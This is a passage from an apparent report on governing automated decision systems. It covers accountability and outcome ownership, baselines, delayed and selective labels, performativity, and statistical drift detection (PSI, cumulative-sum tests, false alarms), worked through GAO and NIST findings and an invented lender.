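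GAO cautions that ten selected cases can't show how common a problem is, so the three "don't know" answers don't mean that 30% of the Pentagon's AI goes unmonitored. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials believed the true number was higher. The survey recorded what officials said, and some of them may have been too far from the project to know. It also ran from June to August 2025, largely while the council wasn't meeting, so the answers may show the department at a low point. The findings also don't show that any system failed because of the gaps.

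Appointing people at the top of an organisation doesn't seem to be enough. According to GAO, choosing a Responsible AI lead for each part of the department was one of the first tasks officials completed. Yet three of the ten respondents couldn't say whether anyone would monitor a particular system. A lead for a whole organisation covers far too many systems to check the decisions of each, so each system's register entry needs to name someone to do that.

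### When a supplier provides part of the system

When an organization buys a system, or some of its data, the buyer and the supplier each hold part of the knowledge needed to run it. The supplier knows how it built the model, what data it used and what it plans to change. The buyer sees the live cases and hears from the people affected. For example, Epic had the development data for its sepsis model, but the University of Michigan's hospitals had the records of the patients the model missed.

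More organisations are likely to face this division. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One Air Force respondent to GAO's Pentagon survey complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

California's inventory has several versions of the arrangement. The state's employment department works with Thomson Reuters to tune the software that looks for fraudulent unemployment claims, and judges its accuracy by false positives and the results of finished cases, so information about errors can reach the supplier. The entries for California State University's exam-monitoring tools and AI-writing detectors describe security, privacy, training and students' right to appeal, but list no accuracy measures or bias audits. The university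 hears the appeals, so it could count how often students win them. That measure would be imperfect because some students who did nothing wrong won't appeal.

Responsibility for the prison department's risk score is divided among several bodies. The score runs from 1 to 5 and predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. People who score 5 face stricter parole supervision and can't join certain community re-entry programmes. The score comes from criminal records held by the state's Department of Justice, and the University of California, Irvine has revalidated the scoring program. The prison department can't change an automated score. Anyone who wants to appeal one has to write to the county that reported the criminal record.

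That route makes sense if the record is wrong, but the county presumably can't help if the record is right and the score is still a poor guide to that person. The inventory describes no other way to appeal an automated score. An outcome owner in the prison department would have the job of noticing how often this happens and raising it with whoever can change the scoring. The owner couldn't fix every case alone, but at least one person would be looking at the whole process.

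At the invented lender, the data team built the model, but the credit records come from outside. Its contract with the data supplier should settle several points before launch:

- The lender can keep a copy of every record it received, with the date, so that it can later reconstruct a decision.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes what a field means, and provides sample data for testing.
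- When an applicant disputes a record, the supplier corrects it or explains itself within five working days.
- Each side names a person who can act on an urgent fault, including at weekends.
- The supplier may use the lender's repayment data only for agreed purposes.
- If the lender stops using the data because of a fault, it doesn't pay for that period.

The second item could have prevented the earlier mix-up of monthly and annual income. A buyer of a complete model would need more, such as notice of each new version, time to test it, and a description of what the supplier counted as the outcome in its own tests. The law may place further duties on either side.

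A small lender may not be able to get all these terms from a large supplier with a standard contract. It can still keep its own copies and test incoming data. But if the supplier won't give any notice of changes, the outcome owner should treat that as a reason not to buy, because the lender would be answering for decisions that someone else can alter without telling it.

### Should one person own the outcome?

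Many people contribute to an automated decision. At a hypothetical lender, engineers chose the training data, a committee set the threshold, a supplier provided the credit record, and a reviewer may have approved the loan. If rents rise and more borrowers default, perhaps none of these contributors did anything wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it makes naming one person as the owner of the outcome seem artificial.

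Shared responsibility is common in practice. In a US federal survey of hospitals, many reported that more than one group, such as a committee, department leaders or IT staff, was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Several evaluators would catch problems that one would miss, because doctors know which alerts are useful and IT staff know when a data feed has changed.

A person can answer for an outcome without having caused it. A head of lending doesn't raise borrowers' rents, but can still have the duty to know that defaults have increased, explain why and get something done about it. The engineers remain responsible for their own errors. Several people can evaluate the system, provided that one of them has to act on what they find. If a group shares the duty to act, each member can reasonably assume that someone else has taken it on.

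It is harder to say how much better one owner works than a group. The Pentagon's council shows that a group can stop meeting for months, and Gorman's account shows that a system can also fail after the person who understands it leaves, but neither case compares the two arrangements. It seems safest to have one owner and a named deputy, with someone else checking each year that both still hold their roles and are doing the work.

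A more troubling objection is that the owner may become a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

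The invented lender's reviewers are in this position. Careful reviewers cut the default rate among the applicants referred to them from 12% to 6%, but their loans still default more often than the 4% predicted for automatically approved loans, because the software sends them the harder cases. A manager who compared only the 6% with the 4% might blame the reviewers for the difference.

Naming a senior owner gives the reviewers some protection, since the duty to answer no longer falls on whoever handled the case last. But the owner can also end up blamed for outcomes they can't control. Suppose the head of lending is the named owner, but the credit committee still controls the thresholds and meets four times a year, and the finance director must approve the hiring of any reviewers. The head of lending would then answer for 140 extra defaults a month without the power to prevent them.

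The organisation should compare the owner's powers with the owner's duties before the owner accepts the role. For example, a head of lending who owns a loan approval system should be able to tighten the approval threshold between committee meetings, spend the maintenance budget, see the loan default figures and get a prompt answer from the data team. If some of those powers belong to someone else, the organisation can transfer them or make that other person the owner. If neither is possible, the owner should write down the limits on their powers and the committee should sign the document, so that the blame for a known gap falls on the people who chose to leave it.

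This reply may be harder to apply in practice. The person with enough power to change a system is often too senior to follow it closely, and an organisation looking for someone to blame has little reason to grant power along with the title. Making the chief executive the owner of the lender's system would solve the problem of power, but the chief executive wouldn't have time to read the defaults report. Choosing the head of lending is a compromise, and it depends on the committee giving up some control of the threshold. Elish's argument is a strong reason to refuse ownership without authority but a weaker reason to have no owner, because blame can still fall on the reviewer who approved the loan.

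## Measuring decision quality when outcomes arrive late

In month 13, the invented lender's senior analyst will receive the first default figures and have to judge whether they are normal. This requires a *baseline*, the recorded level of performance and mix of cases that the organisation compares with later behaviour. A default rate of 5% is high if the committee approved the system at 4%, but low if it approved the system at 6%.

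### Recording a baseline and choosing measures

The 4% default rate in the lender's launch file holds only while 80% of borrowers are salaried, so it isn't a full baseline. The analyst should also record the mix of borrowers and each group's default rate, so they can later tell input drift from concept drift. The record should include the model version, the thresholds and the exact definition of default.

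The baseline should stay fixed. Suppose the default rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month for 20 months, from 4% to 6%. An analyst who compares each month with the one before will see 20 changes, each too small to distinguish from chance. When the lender changes a threshold, it can record a new baseline but should keep the old one.

Some starting values come from past loans. Others, such as how often reviewers disagree with the software, need a pilot or a silent trial. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Here is what the invented lender might record, supposing that its software also suggests an answer for each case it sends to staff:

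| Measure | Baseline | First live figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults among automatic approvals | 4% (salaried 3%, self-employed 8%) | Month 13 | Leaves out everyone the lender declined |
| Borrowers in arrears after three months | 3% | Month 4 | The link between arrears and default can change |
| Declined applicants who would have repaid | Unknown | Never, without extra work | An empty box looks like a zero |
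| Applications approved, declined and sent to staff | 70%, 20%, 10% | Week 1 | A change may be harmless |
| Successful appeals | 10 of 40 a month, under the old process | Month 2 | Many people with good grounds don't appeal |
| Reviewers' overrides of the suggested answer | 15%, from a pilot | Week 1 | A low rate can mean good suggestions or tired reviewers |

The first and third rows are the two errors the lender can make: lending to someone who defaults, and refusing someone who would have repaid. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. If the lender halved its automatic approvals, the default rate on its dashboard would probably fall, while thousands more applicants who would have repaid went without loans.

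An evaluation needs to measure whether a model's predictions are too high or too low, as well as how well it ranks cases, as the clinical systems with good AUCs but poor calibration showed. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* gives another example. Between 2019 and 2024, the AUC of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 to 0.799, which might seem a small drop. But the hospital had to plan for the number of beds needed, and the model's error in predicting that number almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6.

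Complaints arrive early and are easy to count, but the people who complain aren't a random sample. A participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops said people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. Others never complain because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. A month with no complaints is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right, though ten complaints about the same wrong income figure are still good evidence of a fault.

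These measures are different from service measures, such as uptime, response time or the number of applications processed, which can look normal while decisions get worse. The lender needs both kinds, since a late data feed can also make decisions worse, but it should report them on separate pages so that nobody takes good uptime as evidence of good loan decisions.

### What NIST found about monitoring

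Rao and colleagues did their study for NIST, the US government's standards institute, which published it in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the invented lender.

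| Category | What it measures | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Default rates |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Uptime |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Overrides |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Forged bank statements |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Wording of refusal letters |
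| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Access to credit across a region |

Workshop participants and papers reported that organisations often lack three basic things for monitoring functionality: a performance baseline, a threshold for how large a departure from it should prompt action, and *ground truth* (reliable labels to check against). One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" In medicine, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities urge monitoring but don't specify how to detect a fall in performance.

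The NIST study collects what specialists find difficult but doesn't count how many organisations have each problem, so it can't show how common missing baselines are. It also focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, though Rao and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of AI. The difference matters most for ground truth, because often nobody has established what the right answer to a chatbot's user would have been. A loan has a clear outcome, though it comes a year late, and a lender can record a baseline and set a threshold without waiting for a standard.

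### The cost of waiting for labels

If defaults rise from 4% to 6%, the hypothetical lender makes 140 extra bad loans a month, or 1,680 in the 12 months before its first labels arrive. At $2,000 each, those loans cost it $3.36 million.

A *proxy measure* is an early signal used in place of a label that hasn't arrived yet. If arrears after three months reliably revealed the rise in defaults, the lender would have committed itself to only 3 × 140 = 420 extra defaults, or $840,000. The early signal would therefore be worth up to $2.52 million if the lender acted on it immediately.

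Some borrowers who default pay on time at first, and some who miss a payment catch up. Past loans can show how closely early arrears are related to default. Suppose that half of a lender's past defaulters were in arrears after three months, compared with 1% of those who repaid. At a 4% default rate, a month's 7,000 loans would then produce 140 + 67 = 207 borrowers in arrears. At 6%, they would produce 210 + 66 = 276. That increase is nearly five times the usual month-to-month variation from chance, so an analyst should notice it in the first month's loans.

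Arrears stop being a reliable signal of default if the relationship between the two changes. For example, if the lender began offering new borrowers a three-month payment holiday, arrears would vanish without anyone becoming more likely to repay. Each time a batch of labels arrives, the analyst should check whether about half of the defaulters had been in arrears, as before.

Proxies that use only the applications and the model's scores are weaker. Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card and online transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The combination caught input drift at every delay but missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same, much as in the experiment on Lending Club's loans. Arrears have an advantage here because they reflect what borrowers do after getting the money.

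Another method estimates performance from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives 7,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4%, the method predicts 280 defaults. The prediction stays at 280 after rents rise, because rent is not one of the model's inputs. Solozobov warns that such estimates usually become too favourable during concept drift, when the lender most needs them to be accurate.

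The law also limits which proxies an organisation can use. A lender can count missed payments in its own records, but watching borrowers' bank accounts after the loan would be much more intrusive and might require their consent. Rao and colleagues list privacy among the barriers to monitoring and note that activity logs can contain personal data that an organisation may not legally share.

### Why one month can't settle a small group's results

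Suppose the labels have arrived and the analyst wants to know whether a rise from 4% to 6% is real. Even if nothing has changed, the default rate will vary a little from month to month by chance. The *standard error* measures the usual size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the baseline rate and n is the number of loans. With p at 4%, the same rise looks very different in groups of different sizes:

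| Loans in the group | Defaults at 4% | Defaults at 6% | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 280 | 420 | 0.23 points | 8.5 |
| 600 | 24 | 36 | 0.80 points | 2.5 |
| 300 | 12 | 18 | 1.13 points | 1.8 |

A rise of 8.5 standard errors is almost certainly not due to chance. For a group of 300, one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the default rate has changed. Even if its true rate stayed the same, such a group would have 18 or more defaults in about 6% of months. If the lender tracked ten groups of this size, at least one would reach 18 in nearly half of all months. A month with fewer than 18 defaults doesn't prove that the group is doing well either, because a group whose true rate had risen to 6% would still have fewer than 18 nearly half the time.

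The analyst can add a second month's loans to reach 600, where the rise is 2.5 standard errors. That is fairly strong evidence, but it means waiting another month. Combining several small groups gives an answer sooner, but good results in some groups can hide a serious problem in another.

These figures are a little optimistic. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, which fails when a large employer closes and many of its workers miss payments together. It also treats the baseline as exact. If the 4% baseline for a small group came from only 300 past loans, it is as uncertain as the new figure, and the rise is about 1.25 standard errors rather than 1.8.

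Where the law restricts questions about race or religion, a lender can't directly calculate default rates for racial or religious groups. It may be able to estimate them from names or addresses, but that adds errors and raises privacy problems.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Waiting longer won't produce labels for the 24,000 people the lender's software declines each year. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

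Evidence on how rejected applicants would have repaid is rare because few lenders are willing to approve people they expect to default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% had at least three consecutive months of missed payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans it had approved in the usual way.

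This gap shows that Monedo's usual process was screening out many bad risks, as intended. But a lender that uses only the accepted group to predict how a model will perform on everyone who applies can misjudge the model. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, the estimate was typically off by about 0.12. In a simulation, the same method gave an estimate that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%.

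Kozodoi and colleagues propose a correction that keeps rejected applicants in the calculation. It uses an earlier model's score as each rejected applicant's probability of default, randomly draws an outcome from that probability, and calculates the accuracy measure. It repeats this many times and averages the results. On Monedo's data, the correction cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. This is impressive given that the scores came from a model trained on accepted loans, but the data come from one lender with extremely risky customers, and several of the researchers worked there. The correction also requires lenders to keep data about people they turned away, which the researchers acknowledge is a difficult privacy question.

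A more direct remedy is to do what Monedo did on a small scale. The invented lender could approve 20 of its 2,000 automatic declines each month at random, or 240 a year. If 30% of them defaulted, the lender would have 72 bad loans costing $144,000, partly offset by interest from the others. Once the outcomes arrived, it would know the default rate among declined applicants to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether it is turning away many people who would repay.

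The experiment can also harm borrowers, since a person who defaults on a loan they should never have received may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Where the law requires lenders to refuse people who can't afford the repayments, a lender can't legally approve applicants at random from everyone it declined. It could restrict the experiment to small loans for people who pass an affordability check and score just above the upper threshold. It would then learn whether the threshold is in the right place, but nothing about the applicants with the highest scores.

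### Asking experts to check a random sample

An organisation can also have people re-examine past decisions. The US unemployment insurance system has done this for decades. Each week, every state draws a random sample of claims, and trained investigators work out from scratch what the decision should have been. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the yearly minimum at 480 paid claims, or 360 in the ten smallest states. States must also check 150 refusals of each of three types: those based on the claimant's past earnings, on the reason they left their job, and on other matters such as availability for work.

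Checks on denied claims are an important part of the design, but they began late. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* dates the data on paid claims from January 1988 and the checks on denied claims from August 2001. For the more than 13 years in between, the programme could estimate how much money states had wrongly paid out, but not how many people they had wrongly denied.

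The samples are small, so the estimated error rates are imprecise. In the department's specimen report for a placeholder state called ZZ, investigators find that 11.55% of 128 refusals over past earnings were improper, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The investigations are also slow and incomplete. States are supposed to finish 95% of the sampled payments within 90 days. In the 2024 reporting year, investigators completed about 98% of the sampled refusals, but they did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of them, depending on the type of refusal, perhaps because people who were refused have little reason to return investigators' calls.

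The invented lender's analyst already has 100 hours a month to read 200 automatic decisions. A simple random sample would contain about 156 approvals and 44 declines. Because the declines will never get labels, the analyst might prefer to read 100 of each and weight the results afterwards. If 5% of the approvals and 10% of the declines turn out to be wrong, the overall error rate is (7,000 × 5% + 2,000 × 10%) / 9,000 = 6.1%. Without the weights, the analyst would report 7.5%. Hiding the software's decision until the analyst has reached one also helps, since people easily agree with an answer they have already seen.

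Review works better for unemployment claims than for loans, because an investigator can establish whether someone earned enough to qualify, but no expert can know from an application whether the person will repay. An analyst reviewing loan decisions can find that the software misread an income or applied the wrong rule, and would quickly catch a supplier's mix-up between monthly and annual income. But if rents have risen and ordinary-looking borrowers are about to default, the analyst would probably approve the same people the software did.

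Review raises fewer ethical objections than random approval because nobody gets a worse decision for the sake of measurement. It requires lawful access to people's files, including those of declined applicants, which privacy rules may require the lender to delete before the analyst reads them. The lender also needs to decide in advance what it will do about any errors the review finds, because it would be hard to justify recording a wrongful refusal and leaving it in place.

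### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Outcome labels can mislead even when every case has one. Suppose a hospital's warning system predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient recovers. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. Researchers use the term *performativity* for this effect, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome later used to judge it.

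Suppose the invented lender also predicts which existing borrowers will default, and staff offer those borrowers lower monthly payments. Of 1,000 borrowers, the system flags 100. Without the offer, 40 of the flagged borrowers and 20 of the other 900 would default. The offer prevents 30 of the 40 defaults among flagged borrowers.

| | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged borrowers who default | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
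| Defaults that the system flagged | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The predictions are identical in both columns. An analyst who saw only the second could conclude that the system had deteriorated badly and recommend switching it off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem for clinical warnings. Using a published model and its patient records, they assumed that doctors would treat some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that some of those treatments would prevent the bad outcome. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUC dropped, although its predictions did not change. In another simulation, the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points. The measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was then off by about 40%, and the measured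 share of its warnings that were correct was off by about 65%.

They also derive a correction. For the share of warnings that are correct, it is

true share = observed share − (effect of the system on the outcome rate / share of people flagged)

At the lender, the offer reduces defaults by 30 in 1,000, so the effect is −3%, and the system flags 10% of borrowers. The formula correctly gives the true share as 10% − (−3% / 10%) = 40%. But the lender has to know the effect of the offer. Estimating it from ordinary records requires information on everything that influenced both who received the offer and who defaulted, and nobody can prove that this information is complete. The method recovered the true values in the simulations, but Ansari and colleagues haven't shown that it does so in a working hospital.

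This problem has arisen in Scotland, where family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. New patient data therefore partly reflect how doctors responded to the score, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how this complicated work on the next version. Retraining on such data can make a model worse. In a simulation described in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) after a single retraining.

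Good performance figures after launch can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that tries to reduce overtreatment by giving radiotherapy only to the patients its model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays high or even rises. A lender could similarly help its own predictions come true by charging high-risk borrowers so much interest that more of them default.

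A change in AUC does not by itself show whether a model has helped or harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out a simple case with two kinds of patient and one treatment. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients it previously left untreated, a falling AUC means the change is helping, and a rising one means it is doing harm. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients, a rising AUC means the change is helping, and a falling one means it is doing harm. They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed any outcomes. Real hospitals are more complicated, but analysts should still find out what staff did with the predictions before interpreting the accuracy figures.

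The cleanest remedy is a *held-out comparison*, in which the organisation withholds the action from a random group and judges the predictions on that group alone. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain why the group has to be random. Organisations often act only on people who score above a strict threshold. Everyone left out then has a low score, and no reweighting of their results can show what would have happened to the high scorers without the action.

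Pausing the help for everyone would also give clean data, but Chen and colleagues note that the organisation might have to send home or reassign the team that provides it. A randomised trial keeps the team at work, but only the people without help give an unbiased estimate, and there may be few of them. Simply adding everyone else doesn't solve this, because the AUC compares pairs of people, and if half of them receive help, only about a quarter of the pairs consist of two people without it. Chen and colleagues reweight the results of the people who got help to resemble what would have happened without it. In their tests, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

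For the invented lender, a held-out comparison would be fairly cheap. If it withheld the offer from 60 flagged borrowers chosen at random, about 24 of them would default instead of 6. The 18 extra defaults would cost $36,000, and the lender could estimate the share of flagged borrowers who default without help to within about 12 percentage points. It couldn't do this if the law required it to offer help to every borrower in difficulty.

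The objection is stronger in a hospital. Ansari and colleagues warn that once doctors rely on a warning system, withholding its alerts from random patients can put those patients at risk. The best time for such a trial is therefore before the warnings become standard care, while doctors are still unsure whether the warnings help. Later, a shortage of staff can make a trial fairer. If the lender's team can call only 60 of the 100 flagged borrowers, it can choose the 60 by lottery. Forty borrowers would have gone without a call anyway, and the outcomes of those not chosen show how good the predictions were.

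## Detecting drift and sending alarms to someone who acts

The invented lender now has a baseline, but nobody can compare every new figure with it by eye. It needs tests that raise an alarm when a difference is too large, and people to investigate each alarm. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that existing tools largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live production.

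### Measuring a change in the mix of cases

Lenders often measure input drift with the *population stability index*, or PSI. The analyst sorts applicants into bands, usually by score, and compares each band's share of applicants now (actual) with its share in the baseline (expected):

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed adds nothing. A band that has grown or shrunk always adds a positive amount, because the two factors are either both positive or both negative. Suppose the lender divides its baseline applicants into five equal bands, and some months later the shares have shifted:

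| Score band | Expected | Actual | Adds to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. So 0.135 counts as small, but this shift would considerably change the lender's decisions. The software approves the 70% of baseline applicants with the lowest scores, sends the next 10% to staff and declines the rest. If applicants are spread evenly within the fourth band, automatic approvals drop from 7,000 a month to 5,750, declines rise from 2,000 to 3,000, and staff get 250 extra cases.

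If the shift had gone the other way, with 30% of applicants in the safest band and 10% in the riskiest, the index would also be 0.135, but approvals would rise to 8,250. The analyst therefore has to look at the bands as well as the total.

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions. Many firms use a single threshold of 0.2 instead, and Solozobov notes that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rates. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes an alternative by the statisticians Yurdakul and Naranjo, who derive the threshold from the number of cases and bands. For a lender with five equal bands and a baseline of 10,000 applications, chance alone would push the index above about 0.002 in only one month in twenty if it received 10,000 new applications a month. With only 50 new applications a month, that figure would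 be about 0.19. An index of 0.135 is therefore overwhelming evidence of a change in the first case and almost no evidence in the second.

Statistical certainty doesn't show whether a change matters, though. In the earlier example of input drift, the self-employed share of automatically approved borrowers doubled from 20% to 40%, which raised defaults from 280 to 350 a month. The index for that change is 0.196, just below an alarm threshold of 0.2. A lender that knows how each group repays can do better by calculating the expected number of defaults from the new mix and basing its alarm on that number.

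### Adding up small rises

The stability index compares two snapshots. To monitor a rate month after month, the lender can use the *cumulative-sum test*, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to check factory output. It adds up small excesses that would each look harmless alone.

Suppose 1.0% of the lender's new borrowers normally miss their first payment. This sign of trouble arrives before the three-month arrears figure, though it is probably a weaker guide to default. The rate then rises to 1.6% and stays there. A manager who has set an alarm for any month above 2% will never hear about it. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero:

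S = max(0, previous S + observed − baseline − allowance)

The allowance is the excess the lender will ignore each month, here 0.25 percentage points. Each month at 1.6% adds 1.6 − 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.35 points, so the total goes from 0.35 to 0.70 to 1.05. The alarm level is 1 point, so the alarm goes off in month three. The "max" stops the total from falling below zero, so a run of good months can't hide a later rise.

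A tighter single-month limit of 1.4% would have caught the rise at once with hardly any false alarms, because with 7,000 loans a month, chance typically moves a 1.0% rate by only about 0.12 points. The cumulative sum is more useful for small groups. In a group of 600 loans a month, chance would push the rate above 1.4% about one month in seven. A limit of 2% would seldom give a false alarm, but it would take about six months on average to catch a true rise to 1.6%, compared with three or four for the cumulative sum.

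The test still has to suit the size of the group. With only 300 loans a month, seven missed payments in one month instead of the usual three would set off the alarm, and that happens by chance about once every 30 months. Several slightly bad months in a row would add more false alarms. The analyst could raise the alarm level for that group, but real drift would then take longer to detect.

### What monitoring without labels can't detect

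Until the first payments fall due, the lender has only the applications and the model's outputs. In Solozobov's April 2026 experiment on online transactions, such signals caught input drift but missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same, a result explained by the experiment's design.

The transactions covered 182 days, and 3.5% of them were fraudulent. Solozobov divided them into six 30-day windows, trained a simple model on the first and monitored it on the other five using three signals: the distribution of the model's scores, the distributions of 52 inputs, and the uncertainty of its predictions. A formula combined these signals with the age and completeness of the available labels into one score. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways and checked whether the combined score changed.

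| Kind of drift | What Solozobov changed | Windows in which the score moved |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Added growing amounts of random noise to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift | Added noise to inputs and flipped 3% to 30% of the labels | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift with the same inputs | Relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until recorded fraud fell to 0.2% | 0 of 5 |

The last result follows from the method, as it did with Lending Club's loans. All three signals depend only on the inputs and a fixed model, so identical inputs give identical readings. A more sensitive threshold wouldn't help because there is no difference to detect.

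The same reasoning makes the mixed result less impressive, because the monitors responded to the noise in the inputs and would have done so even if the labels had been left alone. The noise was also strong enough to push the stability index for the inputs to about 13 times the value at which Solozobov's health scale reaches zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitors would catch subtle input drift.

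Detection was also easier than it would be in practice. Solozobov counted drift as detected when the score differed by more than 0.05 from a run on the same data without the drift, but a working lender has no drift-free copy of its monthly data. Even with no drift added, the score fell below its minimum of 0.5 in the last two windows because the labels were becoming old and incomplete. An operator who saw only the falling score couldn't have told whether drift or the state of the labels had caused it.

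Solozobov proposes seven kinds of signal but tested only three. Two of the others use information from outside the model, one from complaints and staff overrides and one from early outcomes such as missed payments. They could reveal some concept drift that the inputs don't, though the experiment provides no evidence of how much. Solozobov recommends checking real outcomes at regular intervals shorter than the longest gap the organisation can tolerate. The lender therefore has a reason to protect the time set aside for examining early arrears, even when every chart of the inputs is flat.

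### How false alarms add up

Suppose the lender tests 40 inputs every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. In a 30-day month with nothing wrong, it can expect 40 × 30 × 1% = 12 false alarms. If the inputs vary independently, at least one test will go off on about one day in three. If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the analyst spends 24 hours a month on false alarms. If drift that needs action occurs only twice a year, the analyst will still investigate about 144 false alarms a year. People in that position soon stop looking carefully, which is known as *alarm fatigue*.

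The real number can be much higher when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches at random from one fixed dataset about adults' incomes, so that any alarm had to be false. The experiment covered 30 simulated days and repeated each setting five times. With ten bands per input and an alarm mark of 0.2, the stability index gave these results:

| Cases a day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
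|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

With 50 cases in ten bands, each band holds about five people, so adding or removing one or two changes its share a lot. The invented lender gets about 333 applications a day, which is enough. But if a fifth of them come from self-employed people and the analyst monitors that group separately, that group's daily sample is about 67, and the alarm would go off almost every day.

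Another common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It averaged less than half a day with a false alarm in every 30 days, at every batch size. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data, the test detected the larger shifts on up to 90% of the days. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, also had hardly any false alarms, but it detected almost none of the shifts, so a low false-alarm count is not enough to recommend a method.

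The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter threshold. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of inputs, greatly reduced false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. However, the paper's detailed false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction, so the experiment is poor evidence of the size of the trade-off.

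Suppose self-employed people normally make up 20% of the lender's applicants. With 333 applications a day, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate goes off when the day's share differs from 20% by more than about 5.6 percentage points. If the lender cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, that margin grows to 7.2 points, and false alarms across the 40 inputs fall from 12 a month to about one. But the chance of detecting a real rise to 25% on any given day falls from about 39% to 18%.

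Pooling a week's applications avoids most of this loss. With about 2,333 applications, the stricter test raises an alarm at a difference of only 2.7 points and would catch the rise to 25% more than 99% of the time. Across all 40 inputs, it would give about two false alarms a year. The lender might not learn of a change for a week, which matters little if its customers are changing gradually but a great deal if a data feed has broken. So it makes sense to test for drift weekly and to check daily or hourly for missing values and impossible incomes.

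### Alarms that give no guidance

An engineer may not know how to respond even to a correct drift alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a website where a sudden drop in page visits by younger users sets off an alarm. The engineer can't tell from the statistics whether the drop is harmless and temporary, a real change in the market, or a fault in the company's data.

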